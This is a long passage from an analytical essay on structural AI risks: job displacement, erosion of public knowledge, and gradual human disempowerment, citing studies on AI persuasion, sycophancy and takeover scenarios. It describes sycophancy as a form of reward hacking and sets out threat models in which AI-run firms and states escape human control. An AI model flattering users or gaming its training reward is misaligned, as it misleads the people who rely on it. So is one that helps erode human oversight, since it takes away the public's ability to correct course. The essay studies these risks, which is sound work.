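A sceptic can accept all of this and still say that it is nothing new. Machines have replaced workers for more than two centuries, competition has pushed firms to adopt them, and most people eventually found other work. Yale research reported by Clubic supports the comparison. By its measures, the mix of occupations has changed since ChatGPT's release much as it did when computers reached offices in the 1980s and when the internet spread in the 1990s.

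Older technologies also displaced workers, which is a reason to doubt that displacement belongs in AI safety, but not that it is structural. Structural risks are defined by their causes, which older technologies can share. Power looms impoverished handloom weavers through the same combination of machines that worked as intended, competition between mill owners and too little new work nearby.

Economic displacement can be "ordinary" and still do serious harm. The Harvard Gazette article compares AI with the surge of Chinese exports in the early 2000s, which cost the United States an estimated 1.5 to 2 million jobs between 2000 and 2007 and devastated manufacturing towns while the national economy kept growing. Doug Elmendorf, a former director of the Congressional Budget Office, has worked with two colleagues on a scenario in which AI keeps 3 million people out of work at any given time. He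 thinks significant job losses are very likely over the next two decades, but expects most of the people affected to find new jobs. He also says that AI's effects on the labour market so far have very little power to predict its effects in five or ten years, a caution that applies to reassuring and alarming figures alike.

People who think AI is different usually point to its speed and breadth. The speed argument is sound in principle, since in Esposito and Zhang's model a sudden change cuts paid hours about eighteen times as much as a gradual one. But they describe adoption so far as gradual, and the Yale comparison is consistent with that.

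The breadth of a system's abilities matters more. A weaver who lost her work to a loom could move to a task that looms couldn't do, and the reinstatement effect depends on there being such tasks. A sufficiently general AI system could learn the new tasks too, so firms would give any new work they created to software. People might then lose political influence along with their wages, a risk that no earlier machine posed on the same scale. Current systems are not that general. In the payroll data, employment among experienced workers did not fall, and it grew faster in occupations that depend on knowledge people pick up through practice.

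New firms are a good place to look for a change, because they supplied all the net growth in US jobs while computers spread. Esposito and Zhang cite studies in which business formation rose by 10% to 20% in industries where AI can help people start companies. Those figures come from applications and registrations, though, and many such businesses never employ anyone. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention early evidence that start-ups built around AI have smaller and more senior staffs than other start-ups. If that pattern holds, new firms could keep multiplying without replacing the entry-level jobs that existing firms no longer offer.

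## Is epistemic erosion structural, or a mixture of misuse and misalignment?

Economic displacement happens in roughly one way, when employers find a cheaper means of getting work done, but epistemic erosion happens in many ways that don't all belong in the same class. A forged video, an assistant that agrees with whatever its user says and a council meeting that no reporter attends all leave people worse informed. An AI developer could do a good deal about the video and the assistant, but almost nothing about the meeting.

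Some authors who put epistemic erosion in a single class acknowledge that it has more than one kind of cause. Grey and Segerie call it "systemic", but trace it both to intentional misuse and to "agent-agnostic" pressures, which work the same way whoever is involved. *Systemic Risks*, an online textbook chapter from the same French centre, even puts deliberate disinformation in the systemic class, although it has an obvious culprit. Forethought, a research organisation, distinguishes malicious disruption from the ways AI could make the world harder to understand without anyone intending it. That division is clearer, but it groups a faulty model with a flooded news market, since nobody intends either.

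### Sorting the mechanisms

Grey and Segerie list three mechanisms besides the flood of unverified content and the temptation to stop checking it. AI imitates real people and documents well enough to pass authenticity checks, replaces human experts as the authority people consult, and gives each person content that fits a different picture of reality.

*AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026) groups the harms under persuasion and manipulation, cognitive offloading (letting a tool do one's thinking) and feedback loops, in which people and AI systems draw on one another's output. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes seven threats, three of which directly concern beliefs and information: people's ideas become more alike, individuals' existing views harden, and plausible content is produced faster than it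 can be verified.

These lists overlap a good deal. The table merges them and applies the stricter counterfactual test.

| Mechanism | Would it remain if every system were aligned? | Closest class |
|---|---|---|
| Forgery, impersonation and propaganda | Yes, because a person can mislead an aligned system about their purpose | Misuse |
| Persuasion by many competing groups | Yes | Structural |
| Sycophancy | No, unless the developer wants it | Misalignment |
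| Content that outruns checking | Yes | Structural |
| Lost skills and displaced experts | Yes | Mostly structural |
| Ideas that become more alike | Yes | Structural |
| Errors that circulate between people and AI | Partly | Mixture |
| Separate pictures of reality | Partly | Mixture |

Separate pictures of reality have mixed causes. A sycophantic model can produce them, but so can an honest model that tells each person only about the topics they ask for.

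### Persuasion

The best experimental evidence on any of these mechanisms concerns persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the main design, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it by text with an AI system or a human persuader for about 14 minutes. A control group chatted about something non-political.

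The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points compared with the control group, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points further. The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have said in their place, but it did not significantly improve their results.

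The AI systems lost their advantage only when the researchers made them write as briefly and slowly as the debaters. They made about 12 checkable claims per conversation under that limit and about 37 without it. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners were also poor at spotting falsehoods. Whether they thought their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of that partner's claims that were inaccurate.

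The classification depends on who is using the system and why. A campaign that tells an AI system to spread invented statistics is misusing it, and the developer could train the model to refuse. Since accurate and inaccurate claims persuaded people about equally well, a developer might be able to make the system more truthful without making it much less persuasive.

Persuasion could do structural harm even when it is truthful. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (2022) warns that if many groups use powerful persuasion tools to advance many different ideas, society could split into communities with little dialogue between them, even without deliberate misuse. There is plenty of money for such tools, since *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts worldwide spending at perhaps ten billion dollars a year on propaganda and hundreds of billions on digital advertising.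 A political party that relied on human volunteers while its opponents used AI would probably lose ground, so it would have good reason to buy the tools even if it wished nobody had them.

Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that when both sides have the best systems, influence could pass to the companies that supply them, because a supplier decides which positions its model will argue for. One company could then change the outcome alone, as the single supplier could in the ten-firm example.

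### More claims than anyone can check

Suppose fact-checkers can check 80 claims a day, chosen at random. If 100 doubtful claims appear daily and 10 are false, the checkers catch 8 of the false ones, so 2% of all claims are uncaught falsehoods. Language models then raise the number of claims to 1,000 a day and halve the error rate to 5%. The checkers now catch 4 of the 50 false claims, and 4.6% of all claims are uncaught falsehoods. Claims are more reliable on average, but a reader is more than twice as likely to encounter an uncaught falsehood.

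AI could help the checkers too. In this example they would have to work seven and a half times as fast to bring the figure back to 2%. They might manage that with claims about published statistics, but probably not with claims that require a phone call or a visit.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues regard this imbalance as independent of alignment. They accept that a well-aligned model would refuse to help with the most blatant deceptions. In one such case of misuse, in January 2024, automated calls imitating Joe Biden's voice reached an estimated 25,000 voters in New Hampshire and urged them to save their vote for November. But permitted and accurate material also takes time to check, and a model has no reason to refuse to write it.

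They make a similar point about letters to government agencies, which could become as uninformative as job applications that everyone writes with AI. Officials could no longer treat a long, well-argued letter as a sign that the writer knew or cared about the subject. This would be true even if every letter came from a real citizen who agreed with its contents, so rules against fraud would not help.

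Errors can also circulate. *Quo Vadis?* (2026), a paper on AI in science, describes an apparently fabricated disease called Bixonimania, which first appeared in preprints (papers released before peer review) under the name of a nonexistent researcher. Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and ChatGPT all reproduced it, and so did human researchers who relied on AI output. Each step has a different cause. Somebody planted the disease deliberately, whatever their motive. The AI systems had a false source and couldn't examine patients directly, so their error resembles a mistake, although a more careful system might have noticed the thin evidence. The researchers trusted a tool that usually saves them time.

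*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) describes how this could become routine. AI systems would report the news and other AI systems would take in and spread those reports, gradually contaminating the sources that both people and machines use to establish facts. Better models would slow that process by repeating fewer errors, but they might also make people more willing to trust the errors that remained.

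### Lost skills and shared ideas

Yang and colleagues argue that offloading thinking to AI differs in kind from offloading it to earlier technologies, and that it risks cognitive decline. Alignment doesn't remove that risk, because people have less reason to practise thinking for themselves when their assistant is more reliable.

The evidence of decline, including the early findings in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, is still limited. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues cite research from 2025 in which people working with language models put less effort into questioning how a problem was framed. But people can put less effort into a task without losing the skill, just as someone who uses a calculator may still be able to do arithmetic by hand. To show a loss of skill, researchers have to take the tool away and compare people's performance with what they could do before, or with that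 of similar people who never had the tool.

One person's lost skill is not a structural harm either, since she could prevent it by practising. It becomes structural when competition puts people who practise at a disadvantage, or when other people depended on the skill. A doctor who studies every scan herself before looking at the software's opinion will see fewer patients than her colleagues, and her hospital may object. If doctors everywhere stop doing it, there may eventually be too few people who can tell when the software is wrong, and patients would have lost a safeguard that none of them could restore alone.

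AI may also make people's ideas more alike. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Padmakumar and He, which found that language models can imitate many styles but produce a narrower range of ideas than human writers. In a 2023 experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, people wrote with the help of a model that favoured one side of a question, and their stated opinions moved towards that side. If millions of people write with a few similar models, many people's opinions could shift in the same direction.

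Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues call both this convergence and sycophancy "alignment-caused", meaning that they are side effects of developers' alignment methods, such as rewarding answers that people find helpful and safe. Shah and colleagues treat sycophancy as misalignment, but the disagreement is mostly about words, because they ask whether the resulting behaviour is what the developer wanted.

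By that standard, convergence is usually not misalignment. A developer who wants cautious, consistent answers gets them, and the harm comes from so many people receiving similar ones. The harm is therefore structural, but technical work can still help with it. A developer could reduce it by training for more varied answers, though this would make them somewhat less consistent and safe.

### Sycophancy as a boundary case

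Sycophancy fits the definition of misalignment well, because it comes from the model's training and most developers would not endorse it. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026) classes it as reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what the score was supposed to measure. *Institutional AI* argues that telling the model to be frank will not be enough, since the training rewards agreement.

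According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), simple penalties can fix surface-level sycophancy, but sycophancy in a model's internal representations needs more complex methods. A developer that stops its model from praising every question may therefore leave it just as likely to endorse a user's bad plan.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested 11 models for this less obvious kind. One of their sources was a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers took 2,000 posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models told these writers they were not at fault in 51% of cases. The forum's verdicts reflect mainly American norms and may sometimes be unfair, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap.

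They then ran an experiment in which 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a model set up to be either sycophantic or not. People who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. The effects were larger, at 62% and 28%, in another experiment where 804 people read about invented quarrels. Both experiments measured what people said immediately afterwards, so they don't show whether anyone failed to apologise.

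Participants also rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. This makes sycophancy a boundary case, because the fault is in the model, but users reward it, which gives a company competing for users a reason not to fix it.

### Effects on people and effects on a society

A persuasive or flattering model can change a person's beliefs without much effect on society, and it can also harm a society while making each of its members better informed.

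Suppose 101 people vote on a question that has a right answer. Each is right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is then right about 98% of the time, because the errors mostly cancel out. Now suppose all 101 ask the same assistant, which is right 80% of the time, and vote as it advises. Each voter is right more often, but the majority is now right only 80% of the time. A study that measured only individual accuracy would show a 20-point improvement, even though the group's accuracy fell by about 18 points.

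The actual loss would be smaller, because real voters share newspapers, friends and prejudices and so have never been independent. But the example shows why a finding about individuals can't simply be multiplied by the size of the population. The loss is also structural, because the assistant is honest and useful, and a voter who ignored it would be worse informed without noticeably improving the result.

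Effects on individuals may also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In a separate experiment on charitable giving, an AI system got people to donate about 15p more of a £1 bonus than professional canvassers did. After four and a half months, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

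If a campaign held such conversations with 5% of voters and got the same results outside a paid survey, the shift in average opinion would be about 0.65 points at first and about 0.1 points several months later. The opposing campaign could cancel this small shift by doing the same. But people may talk to an assistant every day, and nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or add to it. Hackenburg and colleagues also stress that the social effect depends on what AI replaces. An hour with a fairly accurate chatbot may leave someone better informed than an hour of partisan television.

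The fear of "filter bubbles" gives another reason for caution. Many people expected recommendation software to confine social media users to opinions they already held. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that this concern was overstated, because ideological separation online is modest compared with separation among people who meet face to face. They think AI assistants could have a stronger effect, since assistants hold conversations, adapt to the individual and increasingly remember past exchanges. This is plausible, but it could also prove overstated, as the equally plausible fear of filter bubbles did.

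It is also hard to know what to measure. If AI makes people's arguments more alike while hardening their disagreements, a national average could show little change in either. Grey and Segerie cite falling trust in fact-checking organisations, but political conflict and social media could account for that without AI. They also quote Anthony Aguirre, who doubts that anyone could work out what share of new posts and images comes from people rather than AI. And there is no comparable society without AI to serve as a control group.

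According to the International AI Safety Report, the evidence for harms from AI-generated media is robust, while the evidence for other risks comes from laboratory studies, modelling and theory. For epistemic erosion, researchers have good evidence that AI can change individual beliefs, but much weaker evidence that it has reduced a whole society's ability to reason.

### A flattering assistant with 200 million users

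In this invented example, two companies each offer a mildly flattering assistant to 200 million people. Of every 100 users who mention a false belief about a public matter, 50 would drop it after talking to a frank assistant, but only 48 drop it after talking to one of these. No user could notice the difference. But if each of the 400 million users mentions one false belief a year, users keep 8 million false beliefs a year that they would have dropped after talking to a frank assistant.

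One company retrains its model to be frank, which halves the total number of extra false beliefs to 4 million. Suppose 5% of its remaining users then move to the flattering assistant each year because they like it better. After five years, the frank assistant has about 155 million users and the flattering one about 245 million, so the total rises to about 4.9 million. Competition has undone a little over a fifth of the improvement. At that rate, it would take more than thirteen years to undo half.

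So retraining one model greatly reduces the harm for a long time, provided the company sticks to it. The bigger danger is that its managers see the falling numbers and bring back the flattery, which returns the total to 8 million at once. If both companies made their models frank, the harm would disappear, but either could then gain users by restoring the flattery. They are in much the same position as the ten firms that automate.

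The 5% is a guess. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues said they would be more willing to use the sycophantic model again, but nobody followed them for a year to see which product they chose. People might tire of an assistant whose advice keeps turning out badly. Businesses that use AI to check contracts or code have a strong reason to want errors pointed out, so competition for their business probably reduces sycophancy. Competition for people who want comfort or companionship probably increases it.

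In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o too flattering, so a company can act even while its competitors' models remain sycophantic. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues consider the withdrawal only a partial fix, because the incentives in training remain. The case may also be a poor guide to milder sycophancy. People can see and mock obvious flattery, but a slight bias is hard to detect in a single reply to a personal question, because such questions rarely have a right answer to compare it with.

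By the stricter counterfactual test, the harm in this example is misalignment, because it would disappear if both models were frank. But competition may keep bringing the harm back, so it is most accurate to call it misalignment with a structural cause, just as the Uber crash was an accident with a structural cause.

That description no longer fits if a company studies its usage figures and decides to keep the flattery. The model then does what its developer wants, so it is no longer misaligned under DeepMind's definition, although users receive the same replies as before. Users aren't misusing it either. Calling the result only structural would be too generous, because the company knows about the harm and could stop contributing to it. Whether sycophancy counts as misalignment can therefore depend on a company decision that examining the model would not reveal.

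### How far work on models could reach

Work on individual models could remove most sycophancy if all the main developers did it and kept doing it. It could also prevent many crude forgeries, though not those from people who use models without safeguards. Developers could make AI persuaders more truthful and give users a wider range of ideas. They could do much less about the volume of competing content or the loss of skills that people stop practising, because both problems may grow as models improve.

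Dividing epistemic erosion into percentages by cause would be misleading, because nobody has measured the mechanisms on a common scale and some of them multiply one another. He, Qiu and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Systematically Rewires the Flow of Ideas* that hidden influences in the way companies develop AI could become dangerous when social dynamics amplify them. Suppose a slant in a model shifts opinion by 2 points, and repetition in the press and among friends triples this to 6. Removing the slant would prevent all 6 points, and stopping the repetition would prevent 4. These add up to 10 points, more than the total harm, so there is no correct way to divide the harm between the model and society.

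Better models could also repair damage that models did not cause. Yang and colleagues think AI could be an unprecedented means of improving how people reason, though not by default. In the region that lost its reporters, an honest assistant could read every council document for any resident who asked and point out contradictions between them. But somebody would still have to find out what the council had left out, and the newspapers no longer pay anyone to do that.

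## Could gradual harms become catastrophic even if every AI system were aligned?

A country can lose its local newspapers and many of its junior office jobs and still recover if its people can change course. The gradual disempowerment hypothesis is that people could lose that ability too, as AI replaces them step by step in the economy, culture and the state. This could happen even if every AI system did what its developer intended, which is the main argument for listing structural risks alongside misalignment. The case that most people could lose power is fairly strong, but the case that everyone would, including the owners of the AI systems, is weaker.

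### Why institutions serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives a detailed account of the hypothesis. Its coauthors include David Krueger, who criticized the terms "accident" and "misuse". The paper begins by observing that economies, cultures and governments give people roughly what they want, though with terrible exceptions. People achieve some of this deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. But Kulveit and colleagues think the less visible influence people have because institutions have never been able to run without them may matter more.

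In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and workers' pay has stayed at around 60% of it for more than a century. A café chain, for example, has to sell coffee that people like and pay workers to make it. Because businesses need people in these ways, the economy works reasonably well for the public even if nobody is motivated by concern for them.

Governments depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. A state that needs skilled workers and willing recruits has a reason to pay for schools and extend the vote, and even a dictator needs guards, who might refuse to shoot. Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", which live largely on income such as oil revenue and can be less attentive to their citizens. This is probably their best evidence, because it comes from real governments that need their taxpayers less. It isn't conclusive, because Norway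 remained a democracy after it found oil, so strong institutions can outlast the need that helped create them.

Culture has depended on people in a similar way. Harmful ideas have often spread, but an ideology that ruined its followers usually lost ground as their communities failed. AI systems that write, select and pass on ideas could keep such an ideology going without healthy human followers.

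The next premise is that AI could remove these dependencies. If future systems become general enough to do both existing and new kinds of work, firms or states that insist on human workers and human oversight would fall behind those that do not.

Kulveit and colleagues add that AI could pursue bad incentives more effectively. Markets already reward some products for being addictive, and a system that can test thousands of variations will probably find more addictive ones than a human design team would.

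People might not notice the change at first, because they could be getting richer. Suppose an economy grows from 100 to 1,200 while people's income doubles from 60 to 120. Their share of the economy falls from 60% to 10%, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. If the price of land rises twelvefold along with the economy, they can afford only a sixth as much land as before. Absolute disempowerment begins when they can no longer afford necessities, because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and materials.

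### Why recovery could become harder

Kulveit and colleagues think that if the state taxed AI profits to pay everyone an income, this could solve the economic problem but create a political one. The government would depend on AI companies for its revenue, while citizens would depend on the government for their living. The government would then have less reason to listen to citizens and a new way to punish them for complaining.

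The same difficulty affects culture. Voters could ask the state to restrict manipulative AI content, but a government that can decide what people see can also use that power to protect itself. Giving voters more direct control over the government would limit that danger, but it would also make policy depend more on what AI-produced culture had led voters to believe.

Companies can also spread the damage deliberately. The tobacco industry used its money for decades to influence governments and public attitudes. AI companies with much more money could do the same, and the resulting laws could make them even richer. People who wanted to reverse this would need wages to fund a campaign, reliable information to win support, and a government that feared losing their votes. They might be losing all three at the same time.

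The links between economy, culture and state can also work in people's favour. Voters who still have political power can use it to protect their incomes, and people with incomes can pay for independent journalism. Kulveit and colleagues accept that such checks exist and argue only that nothing in the links themselves favours human interests. That is a good reason not to rely on the checks, but it doesn't show that the harmful effects would outweigh them.

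### Decisive and accumulative paths

Grey and Segerie's split between decisive and accumulative risks follows the work of Atoosa Kasirzadeh. On her accumulative path, smaller harms weaken society until it can't withstand a shock it would once have survived. *Why do we need social singularity* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises her main example, a "perfect storm" in which manipulation, security threats, surveillance, lost trust, economic disruption and rights violations gradually converge.

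Kasirzadeh's accumulative path ends with a collapse, whereas gradual disempowerment might never involve one. Factories could keep producing and governments could keep passing laws while people's influence over both shrank to almost nothing. The lack of a collapse makes it harder to say when the catastrophe has happened and to rally people against it.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* treats gradual loss of control as unintentional, multi-agent and non-linear. In its example, no system has to disobey anyone for AI to become capable enough for widespread use, displace people from paid work and leave them unable to afford what they need to survive.

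### The Production Web

The AI researcher Andrew Critch has argued for some years that the processes most worth watching are often "agent-agnostic", meaning that it makes little difference who carries them out.

His best-known example is the Production Web, which he and the computer scientist Stuart Russell included in a 2023 study of large-scale risks. In the version that Kulveit and colleagues quote, companies automate their internal work to make it faster. They then prefer to trade with other automated companies, because waiting for a person to approve each deal slows them down. People notice that they are losing control but can't agree on when to slow the technology or how much. Eventually the automated companies supply one another so completely that they no longer need human workers or customers, and their activity becomes harmful.

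For example, an automated mine could sell metal to an automated factory, which makes machines for the mine. If the mine's manager insists on checking every contract herself, the factory buys from a competitor. Replacing her with a more responsible manager doesn't help, because the factory would stop buying from him too. The process is agent-agnostic, like the regional newspapers' switch to AI, where a different editor would have faced the same prices.

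In 2024, Critch put an additional 50% probability on people gradually handing control to AI in a way that leads to human extinction, with most of that risk falling between 2030 and 2040. That is one researcher's judgement, and the story can't support such an exact number. The story also doesn't specify who receives the profits, which matters because if people own the mine and the factory, they could presumably spend the money on themselves.

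### How separate harms combine

Gradual harms could also become catastrophic by weakening a society's ability to deal with other problems. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) develops this idea, arguing that AI will cause several distinct harms, that their interaction will make the total much worse than the sum of the separate harms, and that the total could be large enough to destroy humanity's long-term potential.

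Suppose a government can deal with 10 serious emergencies a year, and AI causes 3 a year in each of four areas: cyberattacks, accidents, false rumours and sudden local unemployment. The government could manage any one of these alone, but together they produce 12 emergencies a year, so 2 go unresolved in the first year and the backlog reaches 8 after four years. If each unresolved emergency also reduces the number the government can handle the next year by half an emergency, the backlog after four years is about 16. Reducing any one of the four harms by two-thirds would prevent the backlog, so it is misleading to ask which of them caused it.

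Bales describes four ways AI could reduce this capacity to respond, and the two standard examples of structural risk contribute to most of them. Unemployment and inequality can lead to unrest, which weakens the state. Rich people can protect themselves with private hospitals and guarded neighbourhoods, so those with the most power to act may have the least reason to. Epistemic erosion makes it harder for people to agree on what is wrong. The fourth way is exhaustion, as when Covid left Britain's health service with little capacity for anything else.

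Bales deliberately focuses on how things could go wrong, to show that a polycrisis is plausible enough to investigate. He acknowledges that harms can also offset one another, as when a dramatic AI accident might lead to regulation that prevents later ones. His list of harms includes cyberattacks and faulty systems, so his model doesn't assume that every AI system is aligned. But aligned systems can still displace workers and help criminals who conceal their purpose, so several harms could still combine.

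### Would aligned AI systems warn people?

The most direct objection to the gradual disempowerment scenario is that AI systems truly aligned with people would help them avoid it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, rough notes on Kulveit and colleagues' paper, argues that the most convincing versions of the scenario either depend on misalignment or end with a small group of people in control.

The notes first give reasons to doubt the economic argument. If AI replaces workers, income goes to the humans who own capital, such as shares, land and computers. An aligned AI system could invest for them as well as any rival. Even if AI systems somehow earned wages, governments could tax more than half of that income and give the revenue to people. Inequality might become extreme, but people as a group would still own the economy.

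People with money would also influence culture, because AI systems would produce it for human customers. And the leaders of powerful states and AI companies could ask a truthful assistant whether their present course would cause them to lose power. If the answer was yes, they would have a strong reason to change course. There would perhaps be only a few dozen of these leaders, in two or three countries, so they could negotiate with each other. The author guesses that the disempowerment of all humans, with technical alignment solved, is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

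*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also points out that handing decisions to AI need not be a loss. People are often selfish and incompetent, and a well-aligned system might carry out their wishes better than they could. Someone who hires a good lawyer gives up many decisions but becomes more likely to get what she wants. The share of decisions that AI makes is therefore a poor measure of disempowerment unless researchers also know whether people can overrule or replace the system.

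One weakness of the economic objection is that shares are worth something only while courts and police protect their owners. That is true today too, but a worker who loses her savings can earn more. If nobody needs her labour, she can't recover after a government takes her shares or stops her benefits. The cultural objection has a similar weakness. Kulveit and colleagues note that culture shapes what people want as well as responding to it, so customers whose tastes come largely from AI-produced content are not an independent check on that content.

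If an AI system that runs a ministry serves the minister personally, she can govern without the officials who might have resisted an illegal order. A system that serves the ministry's rules and targets instead may reasonably refuse when she asks it to abandon them. This is safer against a would-be dictator, but it leaves her with less personal control than the objection assumes.

The critic finds it much more convincing that markets and competition would disempower most people while the owners of capital and the controllers of AI kept their power, even if none of them set out to seize it. That would still be a catastrophe for nearly everyone. Bales argues that it could count as an existential catastrophe if it lasted, because a world run by a few dictators or monopolies would probably never become as good as it could have been. The critic and the paper therefore disagree mainly about whether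 a small elite would also lose power.

### Serving one user and serving everyone

A truthful assistant can warn its user about a collective problem and still give advice that makes it worse. In the ten-firm example, every firm is £2 million a year worse off once all ten have automated. Suppose each manager has an assistant that serves her firm faithfully and warns her about this loss. The ten assistants could together draft a contract in which every firm promises not to automate and pays a large fine if it does.

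The contract would solve the problem if all ten firms signed. But if only nine sign, the tenth can automate alone and gain £2.5 million, while the others lose £0.5 million each. The nine would still prefer this to the £2 million loss if everyone automates. Each firm's assistant, if faithful, would therefore advise it to let the other nine sign. The firms might still reach an agreement, for example by making the contract take effect only if everyone signs. Better assistants would help them find and enforce such terms, but would also help each firm hold out for a larger share of the benefit.

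The workers' position is worse. Suppose automation becomes cheaper and saves each firm £6 million instead of £3 million, with lost sales unchanged. If all ten firms automate, each ends up £1 million better off, so the managers' assistants have no collective loss to warn them about. The workers' own assistants may accurately warn them that they are about to lose their jobs, but without savings, votes or the power to strike, the workers can do little in response.

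Aligned assistants therefore help people in proportion to the power those people already have. A system that served everyone would have to weigh the managers' gain of £10 million against the workers' losses, and its developer would have to decide how to compare the two. Few firms would pay for an assistant that sometimes put former employees' interests above the firm's.

Customers might not want honest assistants either. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* criticises the paper, then tries to make the strongest case for it, which the author finds more convincing than expected. In this scenario, about twenty leading AI developers compete, and hundreds of other firms adapt their models for particular markets. People who hand more control to AI get ahead, and they come to prefer assistants that play down the long-term harm. Those who insist on truthful systems fall behind or change their views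 to fit in.

The systems in that story are somewhat misaligned, though none of them seeks power. According to the notes, this halfway state may not last. With millions of very capable AI systems working on alignment for years, they might either fix the remaining faults or turn out to be misaligned enough to cause a more familiar disaster. Fixing the faults depends on developers wanting to, and competition for users may discourage them, as it can with sycophancy.

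### Four meanings of "aligned"

Part of this dispute is about what "alignment" means. Kulveit and colleagues use the word for how far a system satisfies what people want, individually or collectively, and they apply it to whole societies as well as to AI. An economy can therefore be misaligned by their definition even if each AI system in it follows its instructions. Google DeepMind's researchers define alignment by the developer's intentions, while the objection about warnings assumes that an aligned assistant looks after its user's long-term interests. The table shows how much the answer depends on the definition.

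| An aligned AI system … | Could most people still lose power? | Could everyone? |
|---|---|---|
| does what its developer intends | Yes | Yes, if developers put growth or market share first |
| does what its user asks for now | Yes | Yes, if users compete and ignore later costs |
| serves its user's long-term interests and tells unwelcome truths | Yes, if some users start with much more power | Possibly, if rivals can't make binding agreements |
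| serves the interests of everyone | Only through mistakes | Only through mistakes |

Under the fourth meaning, the objection is true almost by definition, since a system that let most people lose power wouldn't be serving their interests, so it is fair to call gradual disempowerment misalignment "in a wider sense". But a developer can't produce that kind of alignment just by making a model obey instructions, and people disagree about what serving everyone would require.

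Better definitions won't settle the disagreement in the third row. Someone who thinks competition is intense and agreements are hard to reach will expect even well-advised rivals to race towards an outcome they dislike, while someone who thinks a few well-advised leaders can easily strike a deal will not. Research on how AI advisers affect real negotiations between competitors would help more than further argument about definitions.

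### Would people resist?

Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues both describe societies that slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He argues that the feedback loops in their accounts only make things worse, whereas real societies also produce strikes, protests, new parties and sudden changes of opinion. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's metaphor that technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it.

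People also react to what they expect. If enough customers believe a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if it was sound. In the same way, fear of losing work to AI could cause serious conflict before AI can replace most workers. Jedlička calls such a conflict a "social singularity" and thinks it could redirect or even reverse the spread of AI.

This is a strong objection to treating gradual disempowerment as a forecast, because extending present trends for decades leaves out the people who will try to stop them. It is a weaker objection to the claim that the scenario is possible, because resistance can fail. Kulveit and colleagues discuss protest and suggest that AI surveillance could let a state predict unrest and stop it early, with fewer human police who might change sides. They explain less well why people wouldn't rebel before a government had such a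 system.

Conflict won't necessarily help, either. Bales treats unrest over inequality as weakening a state's ability to solve problems, and Jedlička himself expects the disruptions to be severe. A popular movement might win sensible limits on AI, or it might start a civil conflict in which each side adopts AI weapons because it fears the other.

### Is there plenty of time?

Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind say that structural risks leave people, in principle, "plenty of time" to counteract them. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests postponing most work on gradual disempowerment for a similar reason. A hostile AI takeover might leave no chance to respond, but people would understand a gradual problem much better once it began, and they could use powerful AI to help solve it.

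How long a gradual harm takes to unfold matters less than whether people can finish responding before they lose the means to do so. Suppose AI takes 20 years to remove most people's economic and political influence. The evidence takes 8 years to become clear, and governments take 5 more to agree on a response and 4 to carry it out, which leaves 3 years to spare. Now suppose faster AI progress cuts the 20 years to 10, while AI tools shorten each stage of the response by a quarter. The response then takes nearly 13 years and finishes almost 3 years too late.

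The early evidence could also be misleading. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model, based on work by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages rise during the first part of automation and collapse before it is complete. A government that waited for wages to fall before acting would first see them rise for several years. The model shows why a slow change need not give an early warning, though it isn't a prediction.

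Some losses begin before automation. If students expect AI to take over translation, fewer of them will study languages, and schools will stop hiring language teachers. Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment. A country that later decides to rely on human translators will have too few, and training more will take years. Firms that stop training junior accountants would create the same problem.

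Lock-in further weakens the "plenty of time" claim. While most voters still have money and influence, a parliament can repeal a law that lets AI systems own companies. If it tries twenty years later, those companies may pay most of the country's taxes and could threaten to move abroad. The process may still be slow at that point, but it would be harder to reverse. Governments can preserve their options by acting earlier, but they would have to give up some of the benefits of AI before knowing whether the danger was real.

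The hypothesis also might not apply if progress is very fast. If AI went from replacing a few workers to outperforming everyone within months, there might be no long period of gradual disempowerment, and a sudden takeover or seizure of power would be the more urgent danger. Bales assumes that people can keep up with the pace of change, at least with the help of AI tools. Gradual disempowerment is most dangerous when change is slow enough for institutions to keep operating but too fast for them to adapt.

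### What 272 experts expected

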